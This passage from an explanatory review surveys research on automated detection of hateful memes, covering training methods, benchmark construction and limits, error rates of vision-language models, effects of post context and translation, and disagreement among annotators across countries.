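which is 0.69 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.1 at $p = 0.98$. A correct answer with an entropy of 0.1 or less earns a bonus of 0.2, while an equally confident mistake costs 0.05. A mistake also earns the full bonus if the model was no more than about 80% sure, so the reward discourages false confidence.

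On Hateful Memes, macro-F1 rose from 0.745 with standard reinforcement learning to 0.758 with the policy manual, 0.784 when the detailed categories also came first, and 0.811 with the reward for well-placed confidence.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, argue that learning to explain and learning to label interfere with each other. Their method, ProKDA, separates them. Before training, one copy of GPT-4o writes Wikipedia searches for each training meme, and another uses the results to explain the caption, the picture and how they work together. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then goes through three stages:

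1. It learns to produce the background explanations, together with the label and the target of the attack.
2. It learns to answer only whether a meme is hateful.
3. It trains again on memes for which its confidence was below 60%. This stage uses direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one.

On the Hateful Memes dataset, the second stage alone gave a macro-F1 of 0.752. Adding the background knowledge raised it to 0.818, and then adding the third stage raised it to 0.834. Without the background knowledge, the second and third stages together reached 0.803.

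The table gives macro-F1 on three public benchmarks for systems built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. PrideMM contains memes about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement.

| System | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training on labels | 0.752 | 0.784 | 0.777 |
| RA-HMD (retrieval) | 0.802 | 0.810 | 0.778 |
| ExPO-HM | 0.811 | 0.823 | 0.787 |
| ProKDA | 0.834 | 0.831 | 0.803 |

The improvement over direct training is substantial on Hateful Memes and small on PrideMM. The differences between the three specialised systems are less certain because the test sets are small. Hateful Memes and MAMI have about 1,000 test memes each, and PrideMM has 507. ExPO-HM's lead over RA-HMD on Hateful Memes amounts to roughly nine memes.

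ProKDA still misses attacks whose target appears only in the picture. One meme shows people with intellectual disabilities making "vegetable soup" and uses "vegetable" to insult them. The model failed to connect the word with the people in the picture and labelled the meme harmless.

### Is the explanation the real reason?

A convincing explanation may have nothing to do with how the model arrived at its label. Chowdhury and colleagues' prompt asks for the label first and the justification afterwards, so the justification cannot have influenced the label. In one of their examples, LLaVA-7B correctly flagged a misogynistic meme but quoted a phrase that was not in it, "the most dangerous people on the planet". The output alone can't show whether the model misread the caption and accurately reported a bad reason, or produced the phrase only when it had to justify a label it had already given.

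ProKDA's explanations cannot have caused its benchmark labels either, because the model labels a meme with only a yes or no and writes explanations in response to a separate prompt. It also learned to explain from texts that GPT-4o wrote after being given the correct label, which teaches a model to justify a known label rather than report how it reached one.

A model trained with ExPO-HM writes its explanation before choosing a label, so the explanation can affect the label. Human raters judged that the explanation logically supported the label in every case they checked, up from 96% with standard reinforcement learning. But the model still has access to the meme when it chooses, and might have chosen the same label without the explanation. The confidence reward doesn't rule this out, since the model's certainty could come from the picture. A more direct test would replace the explanation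 with one supporting the opposite label and check whether the model's label changes.

Xu and colleagues had three computer science students rate ProKDA's explanations of hateful memes. The explanations averaged 4.06 out of 5 for persuasiveness but only 3.67 for soundness. A moderator who relies on them could easily approve a wrongful flag because the explanation is persuasive.

### Describing the picture in words

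Another approach turns the picture into text and has a language model judge the meme from text alone. The result depends heavily on the quality of the description. Kumar and Nandakumar replaced the picture with an automatic caption in Hate-CLIPper and found no improvement. General captions tend to leave out what matters in a hateful meme, and models trained to be cautious often write "a person" even when the attack depends on that person's race or disability.

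*Read as You See* (Pan, Quan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by asking a series of specific questions. A small vision-language model describes the meme and reports whether it shows people. If it does, further questions cover their race, gender, disabilities and appearance, and whether they are famous. A text model merges the answers into one description and judges it step by step against written guidelines.

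This system, U-CoT+, needs no training on labelled memes. With the text model Qwen2.5-14B it classified 72.5% of Hateful Memes correctly, well below ProKDA's 83.5%. The two small vision-language models used to describe the memes classified only 60.4% and 64.2% correctly on their own.

The guidelines made a modest difference on Hateful Memes, where accuracy without them was 70.1%. On the COVID-19 memes, they raised accuracy from 59.6% to 83.6%. A platform that changes its policy, as Meta did in 2025, could rewrite the guidelines quickly, whereas a classifier trained on the old labels would need new labels. But under rules written mainly about LGBTQ+ people, the text model missed a meme attacking vegans. In other cases, it applied the rules so strictly that it flagged ordinary political satire.

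The image description passed to the text model can also leave out important details. In one meme, the vision-language model failed to recognise Anne Frank, so the text model could not understand a cruel caption about ash. Such failures seem to explain only a small part of the errors, because better descriptions from GPT-4o mini raised accuracy on Hateful Memes only to 73.0%.

A written description makes it easier to investigate why a meme received its label, although the text model's own explanation may still be misleading. A moderator can change "a Muslim woman" to "a woman" in the description, run the text model again and see whether the label changes. Descriptions also create a new risk of over-flagging, because they add identity terms to the text of harmless memes whose captions never mentioned a group.

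## How accurate are the classifiers?

The best specialised system described above correctly labels 83.5% of memes in the Hateful Memes dataset, the most widely used test. That is almost as many as trained people label correctly, and up from about 69% for the best program in 2020. How much this improvement matters to a real platform depends on which memes the test contains.

### Building the Hateful Memes dataset

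Kiela and colleagues started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. After they removed duplicates and pictures that weren't memes, 162,000 were left. Annotators from an outside company then discarded memes that were not in English or that contained content such as nudity, calls to violence or recruitment for terrorism. The team also removed every meme with a slur, which left about 46,000 candidates.

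Facebook had no licence to release the pictures in these memes, so the annotators searched Getty Images for a stock photograph that kept each meme's meaning and put the original text on it. If they found no suitable photograph, they dropped the meme.

Other annotators, trained for four hours in the definition of hate, rated each rebuilt meme as definitely hateful, definitely not hateful or unsure. An expert settled serious disagreements. Annotators then tried to make benign confounders for each hateful meme. If no new picture could make a meme harmless, its caption was probably hateful on its own. After a final round of quality checks, the dataset had exactly 10,000 memes, and annotators had spent an average of 27 minutes on each.

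The test set has 1,000 of these memes in a fixed mix:

| Type of meme | Label | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful only through picture and caption together | Hateful | 40% |
| Hateful through one of them alone, nearly always the caption | Hateful | 10% |
| Benign confounder with a new picture | Harmless | 20% |
| Benign confounder with a new caption | Harmless | 20% |
| Other harmless memes | Harmless | 10% |

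*A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (Lippe, Holla and colleagues, 2020) reports that the 8,500 training memes have a different mix from the test memes. Only 36% are hateful, and more than half of those (1,750 of 3,050) are hateful through the caption or the picture alone. A program trained on them can learn that an ugly caption means hate, but four out of five hateful memes in the test have a caption that is harmless by itself.

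### Scores in 2020

A new group of trained annotators labelled the test set and got 84.7% right. The best program that Kiela and colleagues tried, a version of VisualBERT, got 69.5%. A program that used only the captions got 62.8%, and programs that used only the pictures got about 53%, barely better than guessing.

A caption-only program can score well above 50%, even though the test was designed to defeat such programs. Only the 200 confounders with a new picture share a caption with a hateful meme. Suppose the test set also contains a separate hateful original for each one. A caption-only program gives both memes in a pair the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong and makes at least 200 mistakes in 1,000. It could still reach 80% in principle, because it could recognise the other harmless memes by their captions. A score of 75% therefore does not prove that a system combines picture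 and text.

Facebook followed the dataset with a public competition on a new, harder test set of 2,000 memes. None were hateful through the caption or picture alone, and the organisers picked 674 of the harmless ones because VisualBERT misclassified them. The winner's AUROC was about 0.845, and Lippe and colleagues came fourth with 0.805. VisualBERT's AUROC comes from the first test set, so the gap between it and the winner's isn't an exact measure of progress.

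Lippe and colleagues found that their models did quite well on confounders with a new caption but badly on those with a new picture, as one would expect of models that rely mostly on text. To address this, they gave the models more confounders with new pictures during training. They also averaged the predictions of many models, because training on different parts of such a small dataset changed the predictions considerably.

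### What untuned models can do

Every strong entry in 2020 had been trained on thousands of labelled memes. A platform can now ask a general-purpose vision-language model whether a meme is hateful without training it for the task. *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, which classified about 74% of the original test set correctly. That is better than any program in the 2020 paper and about the same as *MemeTAG* (2026), a recent classifier trained for the task, which scored 74.1%. The older GPT-4.1-mini scored 70%.

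Including examples in the prompt made little difference. With 32 labelled memes, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose to 72.5% and GPT-5-mini's fell from 74.15% to 72.8%. No whole number of correct answers out of 1,000 gives 74.15%, so GPT-5-mini probably gave no usable answer for a few memes in the run without examples.

GPT-5-mini did better on MAMI (Multimedia Automatic Misogyny Identification), where it got about 85% right. MAMI is a dataset of memes from a 2022 research competition. The main task is to decide whether a meme is misogynous, and a model can also be asked to identify the kind of misogyny (shaming, stereotyping, objectification or violence). Half of the 1,000 test memes are misogynous. The higher score may reflect an easier task, since the target group is fixed in advance. It does not show that GPT-5-mini recognizes attacks on women better than attacks on other groups. The same model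 scored close to chance on a test that Bhaskar and colleagues built.

Larger models score higher on Hateful Memes. *Yuvion VL* reports results for several of them on the competition's test set, apparently as macro-F1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.823, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot 0.814, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus 0.786 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.740. Without tuning, Opus 4.6 beat the 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba's researchers had trained specifically for content safety, which reached 0.798. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 84.7% for humans, which is an accuracy on the other test set, but the large gap of 2020 has clearly shrunk. Part of the improvement could come from memorization, because the dataset has been public since 2020 and a model may have seen some of its memes during training.

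The same families of models do much worse on Pramanick and colleagues' COVID-19 memes, where the question is whether a meme is harmful. Sharma and Patil (2026), in *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, tested four untuned models on 354 of them:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 0.778 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.5% | 0.607 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4% | 0.584 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 0.520 |

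Because the prompt allowed only the answers 0 and 1, AUROC is the average of the share of harmful memes that the model flags and the share of harmless memes that it does not flag. Kimi K2.6 therefore performed close to chance. Its accuracy looks better only because the two classes are unequal in size.

Sharma and Patil conclude that general-purpose models have not solved the task, and they attribute the difficulty to sarcasm, cultural context and implicit targets. The prompt is at least as likely a cause. It defines harmful content as content that causes or could cause harm to individuals, groups or society, which is broad enough that a model can interpret a meme correctly and still label it differently from the annotators. In Pan and colleagues' tests, written guidelines raised a much smaller model's accuracy on the COVID-19 memes by 24 percentage points.

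### From the test set to a live feed

Half of the memes in the original test set are hateful. The share on a live platform is far lower, though nobody has an exact figure for memes. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the researchers judged a random sample of posts from the social network Bluesky and found 2.7% unsafe, counting every kind of harm, not just hate.

Suppose that 2.7% of memes are hateful, and that a classifier is right about 74% of both hateful and harmless memes. Out of 10,000 memes, it would flag about 200 of the 270 hateful ones and 2,530 of the 9,730 harmless ones. Only 7% of its flags would be correct, compared with 74% on the test set.

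This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that harmless memes on a platform are as hard to classify as those in the test. Four out of five harmless test memes are confounders, which annotators made to resemble hateful ones as closely as possible. Most harmless memes online are jokes about subjects like cats or football, and a classifier is less likely to flag those. A platform has to label a random sample of its own posts to find out how much less likely, because this can't be worked out from the benchmark.

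The Bluesky study also allows a rough check on a system in use, which combines AI with human moderators. The researchers judged 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled to be unsafe, so by their reading about one in six was labelled by mistake. They also judged 34.6% to be unsafe in a sample of what they call "near-moderated" posts, which Bluesky had not labelled. These figures again cover all kinds of harm and include posts that aren't memes.

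Rebuilding the memes made the test easier in some ways. Classifiers receive clean stock photographs and perfect copies of the captions instead of the blurry screenshots with odd fonts that platforms receive. The rule about replacement photographs also probably removed many memes that depend on a particular picture, such as Pepe the Frog or a still from a famous film, because no stock photograph can replace it. Such memes often rely on knowledge that only insiders share, so the test may well leave out some of the hardest cases.

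Language matters as well: untuned GPT-5 caught only 28% of the hateful memes in Kmainasi and colleagues' Arabic collection, which come from real platforms.

The absence of slurs from Hateful Memes is a more serious gap. Kiela and colleagues removed them because they considered slurs "unimodal by definition", meaning that the word makes the meme hateful whatever the picture shows. That made sense for a test of whether programs can combine picture and text, but the picture can matter a great deal when the caption contains a slur. It may show that the speaker belongs to the group and is using the word about herself, or that the caption is quoting an abuser. Meta's rules allow both uses if the intention is clear. A classifier could delete every such post, or miss every hostile slur, without changing its score on Hateful Memes. Training on the dataset doesn't help classifiers tell these uses apart,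 because the training memes went through the same filter.

Calls to violence were also removed at that stage, although the dataset's definition of hate includes violent speech. A platform can therefore learn little from the test about how well a classifier catches the most dangerous posts.

### Does the surrounding post help?

A meme on a platform usually comes with a message from the person who posted it, but the Hateful Memes dataset doesn't include these messages. They should help classifiers, because the same meme can be an attack in one post and shared as an example of bigotry in another.

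In *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, Xing, Chai and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers' accuracy with M3, a dataset of 2,455 memes and the posts they appeared in. They collected 3.8 million images and posts between January and March 2024 from X, the Chinese platform Weibo and 4chan's /pol/ board. They then removed images with no text or too much of it, which left about 535,000 candidates.

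Three small vision-language models, GLM-4v-flash, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, produced the first labels. Each classified memes, together with their posts, as "hate" or "normal" and sorted the memes into eight categories, such as race, religion and politics. The researchers accepted the labels automatically when the models' answers largely matched. Otherwise, people decided while viewing the image beside the models' answers, and they discarded memes that stayed ambiguous. This left 3,179 memes. Three graduate students then voted on whether to accept each label, and the researchers discarded memes that got only one vote. Of the final 2,455 memes, 1,318 are labelled hateful and 1,137 normal.

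The researchers then tested eight models without any training, first on the meme alone and then on the meme with its post. The table shows how the post changed their accuracy, the share of hateful memes they caught and the share of harmless memes they wrongly flagged (the false positive rate). The false positive rates are calculated from the study's precision and recall figures, and those for GPT-4o are approximate.

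| Model | Accuracy: meme alone → with post | Hateful memes caught | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 7B | 53.7% → 53.7% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 13B | 66.5% → 59.5% | 98% → 45% | 70% → 23% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 76.7% → 77.1% | 58% → 63% | 1% → 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 76.2% → 74.7% | 76% → 61% | 24% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.3% → 86.5% | 91% → 88% | 10% → 16% |
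| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.8% → 85.9% | 83% → 87% | 9% → 15% |
| GPT-4o | 86.3% → 85.5% | 80% → 89% | 6% → 20% |
| Gemini-3 | 67.0% → 73.4% | 42% → 60% | 4% → 11% |

When the models were given the post as well as the meme, accuracy fell for five, rose for two and stayed the same for one, which labelled everything hateful both times. GPT-4o's accuracy changed little, but with the post it caught more hateful memes and flagged roughly three times as many harmless ones. Four of the models changed in this way, with more hate caught and more false alarms. The trade-off was clearly favourable only for Gemini-3, which had flagged very little when given the meme alone. With the post, it caught 18 percentage points more of the hateful memes and flagged 7 points more of the harmless ones.

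Xing and colleagues conclude that current models struggle to combine a meme with its post. In their appendix, however, they write that posts "consistently" improve performance across platforms. With four models tested on three platforms, adding the post raised accuracy in six of the twelve comparisons and lowered it in the other six. Accuracy rose on all three platforms for Gemini-3 and fell slightly on all three for Qwen3-VL-8B.

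Biased labels are a possible but weak explanation for why a classifier would do worse at the basic choice between "hate" and "normal" when it is given the post as well as the meme. Three models first proposed the labels, and they had been given the posts, so any bias they left should favour a classifier that is given the posts too. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the three, had the highest accuracy on the meme alone, perhaps because it was tested partly on labels it had helped propose. Yet its accuracy fell when it was also given the post, as it had been during labelling.

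The suspicion is much stronger for the eight categories. Six of the eight models got worse at naming the category when they saw the post, but the initial category labels came from models that were told to go by the content of the image and were not shown the post. If a post turns a meme about politics into one about race, a model that takes the post into account will disagree with a label based on the image, and the study will count that as a mistake.

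The way the memes were selected may also exclude or mislabel subtle ones. When a meme's meaning depends on a subtle remark in the post, three small models are likely to disagree about it or make the same mistake. Memes they disagree on may be discarded, and a shared mistake stays in the dataset unless the students catch it. In a check of 200 labels on which the models had agreed, all three students accepted 181, and only 3 labels got just one vote. But the students saw each label before voting, and it is easier to accept a plausible label than to come up with a different one. Sharma and Patil used a similar procedure for their own dataset: GPT-5.5 wrote the labels, three other models judged them, and people reviewed only what had passed with a confidence of at least 0.9. Datasets made this way will tend to lack the memes that confuse models.

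In M3, the hate label is also closely tied to the platform a meme came from. The results for each platform imply that about 1,060 of the 1,318 hateful memes come from 4chan, while most of the memes from X and Weibo are normal. A program that labeled every 4chan meme hateful and every other meme normal would be right about 76% of the time, which is better than Gemini-3 did even with the posts. M3's "hate" label also covers hostility between political parties, which the 2020 definition leaves out, so a model that applies the narrower definition scores lower.

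The study is reasonable evidence that a platform can't just add the post to the prompt and expect better decisions, particularly if it wants to avoid false alarms. It is weak evidence about what models could do with context, because nobody knows how many of the 2,455 memes can't be judged correctly without the post. To find out, people would have to label each meme twice, once on its own and once with the post, without help from a model. The memes whose label changed would make a much better test.

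## Do people agree on which memes are hateful?

People often disagree about which memes are hateful. A classifier's accuracy is measured against a dataset's labels, but each label usually combines the judgments of several people who may have disagreed. For EXIST 2025, a research competition on detecting sexism, six annotators judged each meme. Arcos, Rosso and Gomis-Vicent (2026) report in *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* that the annotators split evenly on about 15% of the 3,984 training memes. A classifier that labels one of those memes either sexist or not sexist will contradict half of its annotators.

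### How several opinions become one label

In 48 of the hate speech datasets surveyed in *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), the creators settled disagreements between annotators by simple majority vote. In 27 they brought in extra annotators, and in 9 they discarded the disputed items. The creators of 78 datasets, more than half of those surveyed, give no demographic information about their annotators, so readers can't check whether any of them belonged to the groups under attack.

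When three people vote on a label, a two-to-one split produces the same majority label as a unanimous vote. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) measured how often such splits occur. They studied YouTube comments rather than memes, but they kept every vote. Three native speakers of the same Arabic dialect (Saudi, Egyptian or Moroccan) judged whether each of 6,731 comments was sexist, and they disagreed on 34% of them. Of the comments labelled sexist by majority vote, 43% had only two of the three votes.

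Annotators seem to have disagreed because they drew the line in different places. One Moroccan annotator called 33% of the comments sexist, while another called 55% sexist. Carelessness doesn't explain the disagreement, because each annotator got at least 95% of the clear-cut test comments right, and annotators repeated their first judgement 93% of the time when the researchers slipped in an earlier comment again.

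Researchers can train a model on annotators' individual votes. With soft labels, a comment that two of three people called sexist gets a target of 0.67 instead of 1. They can also train the model to predict each annotator's vote separately. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that soft labels made predictions match the votes more closely on disputed comments but less closely on unanimous ones.

They also compared GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model that they did not train for the task, with smaller Arabic models that they did. The macro-F1 scores were close (0.80 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.77 for the best of the smaller models with ordinary labels), but GPT-5.6 Terra tended to wrongly flag religious advice about modest dress, while the smaller models missed sexism that was only implied. All the models made more mistakes on disputed comments, and in those cases at least one annotator often agreed with the model.

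### Measuring agreement

The share of items on which two people agree can be misleading, because two people who both call most memes harmless will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of memes on which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same number of "hateful" labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

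Suppose two annotators each call 20 of 100 memes hateful, and 10 memes are in both sets. They agree on these 10 and on the 70 that neither marked, so observed agreement, $p_o$, is 0.80. Expected chance agreement is $0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.68$. Kappa is $(0.80 - 0.68) / (1 - 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32$, or about 0.38. If each had called half of the memes hateful, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60.

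Reported kappa values vary widely. Kmainasi and colleagues reported an average of 0.91 on whether an Arabic meme is hateful, while the six EXIST annotators reached 0.28 on whether a meme is sexist, measured with a version of kappa for larger groups. The two groups answered different questions and were also prepared differently. Kmainasi and colleagues trained three native speakers over several rounds on one set of written guidelines. A high kappa shows that the annotators applied the rules in the same way, but people without that training might still reject the labels.

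People can disagree about what a meme portrays even before they judge whether it is hateful. For *IRON-Meme* (2026), three annotators recorded which social groups each of 1,410 memes portrayed, from whose viewpoint, and in what roles. They agreed completely on only 31% of the memes. Complete agreement is hard to reach when each meme needs several labels, but people who disagree about which groups a meme portrays will probably also disagree about which groups it attacks.

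### The same memes in five countries

*Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) tested how much nationality matters by showing the same 300 memes to people in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China. The memes came from an English-language website where users add captions to familiar pictures. The researchers removed wordplay, translated the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and had native speakers correct the translations. The study had 445 annotators. At least five from each country judged each meme in their own language, and the majority view became that country's label.

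On average, the labels from any two of the five countries matched for 74% of the memes. The United States and Germany agreed most often (78%) and the United States and India least often (67%). All five countries agreed on only 44% of the memes.

Nationality explains only part of the disagreement. When the researchers repeatedly drew two random groups of five annotators from all the countries combined, the groups' labels matched for only 79% of the memes on average. Agreement on everyday memes is probably higher, because the researchers deliberately included memes that two annotators had labelled differently in an earlier round, and these made up a fifth of the collection.

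Some annotators disagreed because they didn't all have the same background knowledge. Only the German annotators labelled a meme captioned "just in time for new year in cologne" as hateful. People filed about 1,200 criminal complaints over New Year's Eve 2015 in Cologne, nearly half of them about sexual offences, and the events set off a bitter argument over refugees. Someone who doesn't know about that night can't see the accusation in the meme.

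Other disagreements were probably about values. Agreement was lowest on memes about transgender people, at 61% on average and 42% between the United States and China, which is below the 50% expected from random labelling. These memes used only three of the 45 picture templates, so the figures come from few examples. The researchers also asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain the disagreements between those two countries. Over half of the explanations concerned social norms or sensitivity about minorities, and only 5% concerned language errors.

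Bui and colleagues then tested five large vision-language models, all now old, without giving them any examples. They varied the language of the memes and whether the prompt repeated the caption, which made 50 combinations of model and input. In 42 of these, the model's answers matched the American labels more closely than any other country's. On the English memes, GPT-4o's answers matched 75.8% of the American labels and 63.1% of the Indian ones.

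American norms in the training data are a natural explanation, but the test may also have favoured the United States. American annotators called the fewest memes hateful (51%, compared with 63% in China), so a model that flags few memes would tend to match them best. The political topics also came from issues in a US election.

Writing the prompt in another country's main language made no reliable difference to how often models matched that country's labels, and naming the country in the prompt usually lowered the match rate slightly. Training worked better. Qwen2-VL 7B, a small model, matched 62.3% of the Indian labels before training and 69.4% after training on Indian labels. But it reached 68.1% after training on Mexican labels, so most of the gain came from training on the task in general. Using Indian labels instead of Mexican ones added about four matches out of 300 memes.

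### Native memes and translated captions

Testing a model on translated American memes can't show how well it understands jokes that people in Cairo or Dhaka make for one another. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, therefore used existing datasets in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. They prompted seven vision-language models in either English or the meme's own language. Some prompts contained no examples, and others contained, for each label, one example that native speakers had picked as typical.

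The German results deserve little weight. Bui and colleagues describe the German dataset, GerMemeHate, as a translation of English captions, so its memes are not native German ones. Also, most of the stronger models' error rates in German are multiples of one eighth or one eleventh, which suggests that the test contained only about eight harmless memes and eleven hateful ones.

Platforms commonly translate foreign posts into English before checking them. To test the effect of this, the researchers ran each caption through Google Translate and left the picture unchanged. Every model did worse with translated captions than with the originals. This may be partly because the translated caption was in a different language from the words in the picture. But translation also loses meaning. Native speakers rated how well the meaning was preserved on a scale up to 4, and the average was 3.75 from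 Arabic to English but only 2.89 from Spanish to English.

The model wrongly flagged an Arabic meme that was a harmless joke. In it, someone complains to their partner during a lovers' quarrel, and the partner reacts with exaggerated innocence. Google Translate renders the complaint as "You made me hate girls." Read literally, the English sentence declares hatred of people because of their sex, which Meta's rules explicitly banned until January 2025. Each word is translated correctly, but the verb is weaker in colloquial Arabic, so the sentence means something like "you've put me off dating" and expresses exasperation with one partner rather than a view of women.

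Wang and colleagues blame safety training that teaches models to react to "hate" next to the name of a group. That is plausible, but a single example isn't enough to show it. Translation can also hide hate. They found that sarcastic lines in Bengali memes often became bland statements in English, which a model then classified as harmless.

The error rates on Arabic memes in their original language show how much depends on the prompt:

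| Model | Prompt | Harmless memes flagged | Hateful memes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | English, no examples | 22% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Arabic, no examples | 57% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Arabic, one example per label | 10% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | English, no examples | 4% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Arabic, no examples | 2% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Arabic, one example per label | 4% | 33% |

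With an Arabic prompt and no examples, GPT-4o-mini flagged 57% of the harmless memes. Wang and colleagues found that it was reacting to slang and aggressive words even when the meme was sarcastic or benign. Adding examples cut false flags to 10% but raised the share of hateful memes that the model missed from 7% to 36%. In the Arabic dataset, where 13% of the memes are hateful, that would mean about 410 fewer false flags and about 38 more missed hateful memes per thousand memes. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged almost none of the harmless memes but missed about half of the hateful ones unless it had examples.

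Wang and colleagues recommend prompts in the local language, but their average scores give this little support. When prompts contained no examples, switching from English to the local language lowered the average F1 score of five of the seven models.

OpenAI and Google have since superseded both models in the table, so a platform would no longer get these exact rates. A newer model isn't necessarily better at detecting hateful memes, though. On Kmainasi and colleagues' Arabic memes, Gemini 2.5 Pro, given no examples, caught 46% of the hateful ones, while the newer but lighter Gemini 3.5 Flash caught only 10%. Their results imply that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrongly flagged under 1% of harmless memes, compared with 6% to 7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

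Kmainasi and colleagues examined the hateful memes that Gemini 2.5 Pro missed and found that it had read the dialect and recognised the picture correctly, but had classified sectarian or misogynistic attacks as humour. Many of its false alarms were crude jokes that the annotators had labelled not hateful. The model interpreted these memes well enough but drew the line between joke and attack in a different place from the annotators, much as the Moroccan annotators disagreed with one another about where it lay.

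### Rude tone and intolerant content

People may also disagree because judging whether a meme is "hateful" involves judging both its tone and its content. Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hate*, separated the two by relabelling 2,030 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset. They called a meme uncivil if its tone was rude, disrespectful or dismissive. They called it intolerant if its content threatened democracy and pluralism, for example through prejudice, calls for segregation or stereotypes that disqualify a group. By these definitions, swearing about the weather in a caption is only uncivil, and politely proposing that members of some religion lose the vote is only intolerant.

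Rudeness and intolerance usually went together, but not always:

| | Tolerant | Intolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 50% | 6% |
| Uncivil | 13% | 31% |

A program that detected rudeness perfectly and labelled every rude meme intolerant would be right for 81% of these memes, the same accuracy GPT-5.1 achieved when asked about intolerance directly. It would wrongly flag the 13% that are rude but not intolerant and miss the 6% that are intolerant but polite. A classifier could therefore learn to rely on tone instead of identifying intolerance.

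The dataset's original labels follow content more than tone. "Hateful" matched "intolerant" for 89% of the memes and "uncivil" for 80%. The main exception was memes intolerant of political opponents. Only 35% of these were labeled "hateful", as expected, since the definition doesn't protect political views.

Separating the questions did not remove disagreement. The two expert annotators agreed on 88% of the memes for tone (kappa 0.77) and 90% for content (kappa 0.78). The third annotator, a trained non-expert, agreed with the first expert about tone on 71% of the memes, but the kappa was only 0.39.

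Herrmann and colleagues then trained two open models, first on the original "hateful" label alone and later on the tone and content labels together. They did not train GPT-5.1.

| Model | Target | Harmless memes flagged | Harmful memes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | Hateful | 1% | 75% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | Intolerant | 9% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Hateful | 4% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Intolerant | 9% | 36% |
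| GPT-5.1 | Hateful | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | Intolerant | 21% | 16% |

After training on tone and content, the open models missed far fewer of the memes they were meant to find, but wrongly flagged somewhat more harmless ones. The training may not explain all of the change, because the target also changed, from hateful memes to intolerant ones. GPT-5.1 had almost the same error rates for both targets, which suggests that the new target was not simply easier, at least for that model. GPT-5.1 missed far fewer memes than either open model, but wrongly flagged more than one in five harmless memes.

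Herrmann and colleagues treat a smaller gap between the two error rates as an improvement, but whether it is one depends on how common harmful memes are. If 2.7% of memes are harmful, LLaVA at its new error rates would catch about 60 more harmful memes in every 10,000 memes and flag almost 800 more harmless ones. A platform that worries about silencing people could reasonably prefer the old rates, despite their larger gap.

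Training Qwen2.5-VL on all three labels together gave the best accuracy. It correctly classified 82% of the test memes as hateful or not, up from 77% with the original label alone, but the researchers do not report separate rates of false flags and misses for this version. The gain is also uncertain, because when they repeated the training five times and tested on a different set of memes, average accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%, and the runs typically varied by 9 to 15 points.

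### Whose judgement should set the label?

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive labelling. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own opinions, so disagreement shows how opinions vary, as in a survey. In prescriptive labelling, annotators must apply one written view whatever they think themselves, so disagreement means that somebody misread the rules or that the rules are unclear. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends prescriptive labelling for building a moderation system.

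The best argument for a single policy everywhere is that people can know the rules before they post and cite them when they appeal. The same meme gets the same treatment whether the reviewer is in Texas or Delhi. A common policy can also protect a minority that most of its neighbours dislike, since local opinion doesn't decide whether an attack on the group counts as hateful.

The main difficulty is that people given the same definition of hate speech apply it differently. Bui and colleagues gave annotators in all five countries the same United Nations definition, with examples, and got five different sets of labels. Longer training would probably have narrowed the gap, as it seems to have done for Kmainasi and colleagues. But somebody has to decide what the training teaches about hard cases, so a policy meant to be universal may reflect the assumptions of one head office. Herrmann and colleagues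 call the choice of what to moderate a governance decision, and a platform cannot settle it by collecting more annotations.

Others think the label should follow the views of local people or of the group that a meme targets. These people know the codes, the history and the jokes, and the targeted group bears the harm when a moderator gets it wrong. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites earlier research in which people with lived experience of a subject interpreted posts differently from graduate students without it. A majority vote can easily override this knowledge. If a group makes up a tenth of the population and a platform picks three annotators at random, the group will have a majority on fewer than 3% of panels.

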